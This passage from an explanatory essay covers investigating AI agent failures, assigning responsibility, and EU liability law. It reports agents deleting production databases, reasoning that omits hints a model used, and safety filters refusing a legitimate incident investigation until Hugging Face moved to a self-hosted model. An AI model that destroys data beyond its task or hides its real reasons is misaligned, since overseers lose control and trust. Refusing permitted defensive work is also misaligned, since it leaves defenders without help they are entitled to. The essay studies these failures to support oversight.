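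| Instructions, including standing rules | Did anyone ask for the environment to be deleted? |
| Inputs, including pages the agent read | Did the advice come from an outdated wiki? |
| Commands, with times and results | Did the agent or a person run the deletion? |
| Permissions at that moment | Could the agent have done this with its intended access? |
| Approvals, refusals and overrides | Who approved the action, and how long did they have? |
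| History of the code | Did an AI tool write the July update? |

The model and permissions an agent had at the time of a failure are hard to recover later, because the supplier may have replaced the model and somebody will probably have corrected the permissions. The same model given the same instructions can act differently when run again, so an investigator needs a record of what the agent did.

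An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a record of its commands. PocketOS's founder published what he called a written confession from the agent that deleted the company's database, but a model asked why it did something writes a plausible account that may not give the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. An investigator can use an agent's explanation as a lead, then check it against the commands the agent ran.

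The agent must also be unable to alter its own log. For high-impact defences, SecODD recommends a one-way channel that can add records to the store but not change them. The framework scores completeness as the share of required records that are available, and a defence passes at 95 per cent. That seems too mechanical, because a defence with 20 required records could pass with only the list of permissions missing, which is the record people would most want to see in the Kiro case.

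### Locating the faulty step

Even when records are complete, they can be too long to read, particularly when several agents work together. One agent may plan the task, another search for information and a third write the code. If the result is wrong, someone has to find out which agent made the mistake and when.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. The researchers collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

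The models searched the log for the error in three ways: reading it all at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the best result for the exact step was only 14.2 per cent. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step.

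*AgenTracer* (2025) improved on this by training a small model for the task. The training examples came from successful runs with errors planted in them, so that the cause of failure was known, and from failed runs replayed with one action corrected. The model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18 percentage points on the earlier benchmark. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones handle long logs much better, so accuracy has probably risen. But teams should still test any such tool on failures whose causes they already know.

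Engineers can also use replay to check a diagnosis. If a tool identifies step 40 as the cause of a failure, they can restore a copy of the system as it was just before that step, correct the action and see whether the task succeeds. They need to do this several times because the agents may act differently on each run. They also need a safe copy, which is easy to make for a programming task but much harder for a company network during an attack.

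The definition of a decisive error suits some failures better than others. In Microsoft's outage, correcting any one of several conditions might have prevented the collapse, and the definition would select the July update only because it came first. In the Kiro case, the earliest correctable step may have been the grant of permissions. That happened before the agent started, so a tool that reads only the agent's log would miss it and always attribute the failure to the agent.

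### Reconstructing 17,000 events

AI has already helped with the easier task of establishing what happened. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, describes how it investigated a July intrusion by an automated agent system. The log of the intruder's actions had more than 17,000 events. At one minute per event, a person would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read it.

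Hugging Face had AI agents go through the log to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and other credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from actions meant to distract. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't report how many mistakes the agents made. The intruder might still be able to use any credential they missed, but the company also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which was sensible because the analysis may have been incomplete.

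The investigation stalled at first because the log contained real attack commands, and commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked the requests, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

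In August 2026, *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, used the same case to argue that defenders depend too much on models whose rules somebody else sets. Talos says the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response. Most organisations would find the switch harder than Hugging Face did, because hosting open-weight models isn't their business. Talos recommends measuring how often a model refuses legitimate work, and perhaps using software that automatically sends refused requests to a model the organisation controls.

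A tested fallback seems clearly right, and Hugging Face recommends one. The argument for removing the filters altogether is weaker. The filters exist because the same analysis could help an attacker, and Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A provider could instead verify security teams beforehand and give them fewer restrictions. Those teams would still depend on the provider during an emergency, so they would want the fallback anyway.

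### Dividing the responsibility

Knowing the cause does not settle who should answer for it. Kang and colleagues try to settle part of this in advance. For each party, SecODD sets out a role, the authority that goes with it, the duties, and the evidence that party must be able to produce:

| Role | Authority | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the defence, and its SOC supervisor | Suspend the defence or move it to a safe state | Set its limits, approve serious actions, rehearse overrides and rollbacks | Versions of the limits, approvals, records of drills and halts |
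| Supplier of the AI system | Send urgent updates, withdraw faulty playbooks | Test the system within its limits, disclose known weaknesses, update on time | Model versions, test reports, proof of updates |
| Outside company that monitors the network | Hold back actions awaiting approval, trigger an official report | Monitor as agreed, preserve records, help the investigation | Log of warnings passed on, incident reports |

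The pairing of duties with authority is the most useful part, because it would be unfair to blame a night-shift analyst for not halting a defence they had no authority to halt. In the scenario where a defence mistakes a planned migration for an attack, the organisation is at fault for not entering the migration in the limits. The auditor also faults the supplier for not testing how changes in its data affect the defence, and the infrastructure provider over the delivery of logs. The finding about logs is odd, because the auditor judges the records complete in the same audit.

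SecODD also has a formula for how strongly the evidence points to the organisation that used the defence:

*L* = *α* × *O* + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × *V*.

Here *O* is 1 if the action was outside the declared limits and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden it in time. *V* is 1 if the organisation broke one of seven conditions of due care, which include independent testing, protected logs, timely updates and rehearsed overrides. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are policy choices.

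If every weight is 1 and staff had a 95 per cent chance of intervening in time, the migration scenario gives 1 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.05. In the scenario where a wrong clock leads a defence to lock out a whole company, people heard about it only afterwards, so *P* is 0 and the result is at least 2. It may be 3, because human approval is also one of the seven conditions, so the same failing can count twice.

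Kang and colleagues describe *L* as a way to organise an investigation, not a formula for damages, and it leaves out the size of the harm. It measures only the user's side, so a low score does not show that the supplier was at fault. The framework calls its seven conditions a "safe harbor", but meeting them gives no legal immunity. Courts and insurers might still find a record of meeting them persuasive.

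### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, and a machine can't meaningfully bear the blame. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons.

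Critics reply that people can be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. A dog owner can't foresee which visitor the dog will bite but can keep it on a lead. Similarly, a company that lets an agent change its live database can know that it might delete data without predicting the exact command. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) accept that there are gaps but distinguish several kinds. For example, an official may owe the public an explanation for a failure even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

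Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure and so protect the company and its technology, even if that person had little control. Quinn essentially makes this complaint about Amazon. The complaint would be fair if somebody else had set the engineer's permissions and the company had pressed staff to use the agent, but less fair if the engineer had knowingly bypassed a safeguard.

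The critics are more convincing about the failures in this field. In each failure, somebody chose the permissions, the tests and the limits, and the difficulty is usually that responsibility is spread among many people, most of whom did only a small thing wrong. Matthias's argument fits a rarer case, in which a company tested a defence properly, set reasonable limits, kept trained staff on duty and still blocked a hospital's computers by mistake. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but the hospital still needs compensation, and the law can require someone to pay it without finding anyone blameworthy.

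### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for some losses caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date.

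Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. If a faulty defence program wiped the family photos from a customer's home computer, the customer might have a claim. The car-rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would not, because they are businesses. They would have to rely mainly on their contracts, in which software suppliers usually limit their liability.

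The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving a cause inside complicated software. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions, but that would be hard without good logs.

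Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose only after they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive therefore suits AI products that change after sale better than the 1985 law it replaces does. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on a company's fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

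### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act tries to keep insecure products off the market. It covers products with digital elements, such as apps, routers and smart locks. Manufacturers must assess risks, check components from other suppliers, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. They have these duties whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Mayoral-Vilches explains that the law has been in force since December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for successive reports. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

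Mayoral-Vilches argues that the law already lags behind AI. The law bars manufacturers from releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but an AI agent may find an existing flaw a week after release. The product's certificate would still be correct about what people knew at release, but it would be of little use to a buyer. Attackers may also exploit flaws before manufacturers can fix them. Mayoral-Vilches therefore wants AI agents, which his company builds, to check products continuously.

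The criticism applies more strongly to the certificate than to the whole law, because the duty to handle vulnerabilities continues after release. It is still relevant to coding agents, because a manufacturer has to repeat the assessment only after a "substantial modification". An agent that makes several hundred small changes a month could turn a product into a very different one without any single change seeming substantial. Manufacturers would be wise to judge those changes together, which they can do only if they have kept a record of them.
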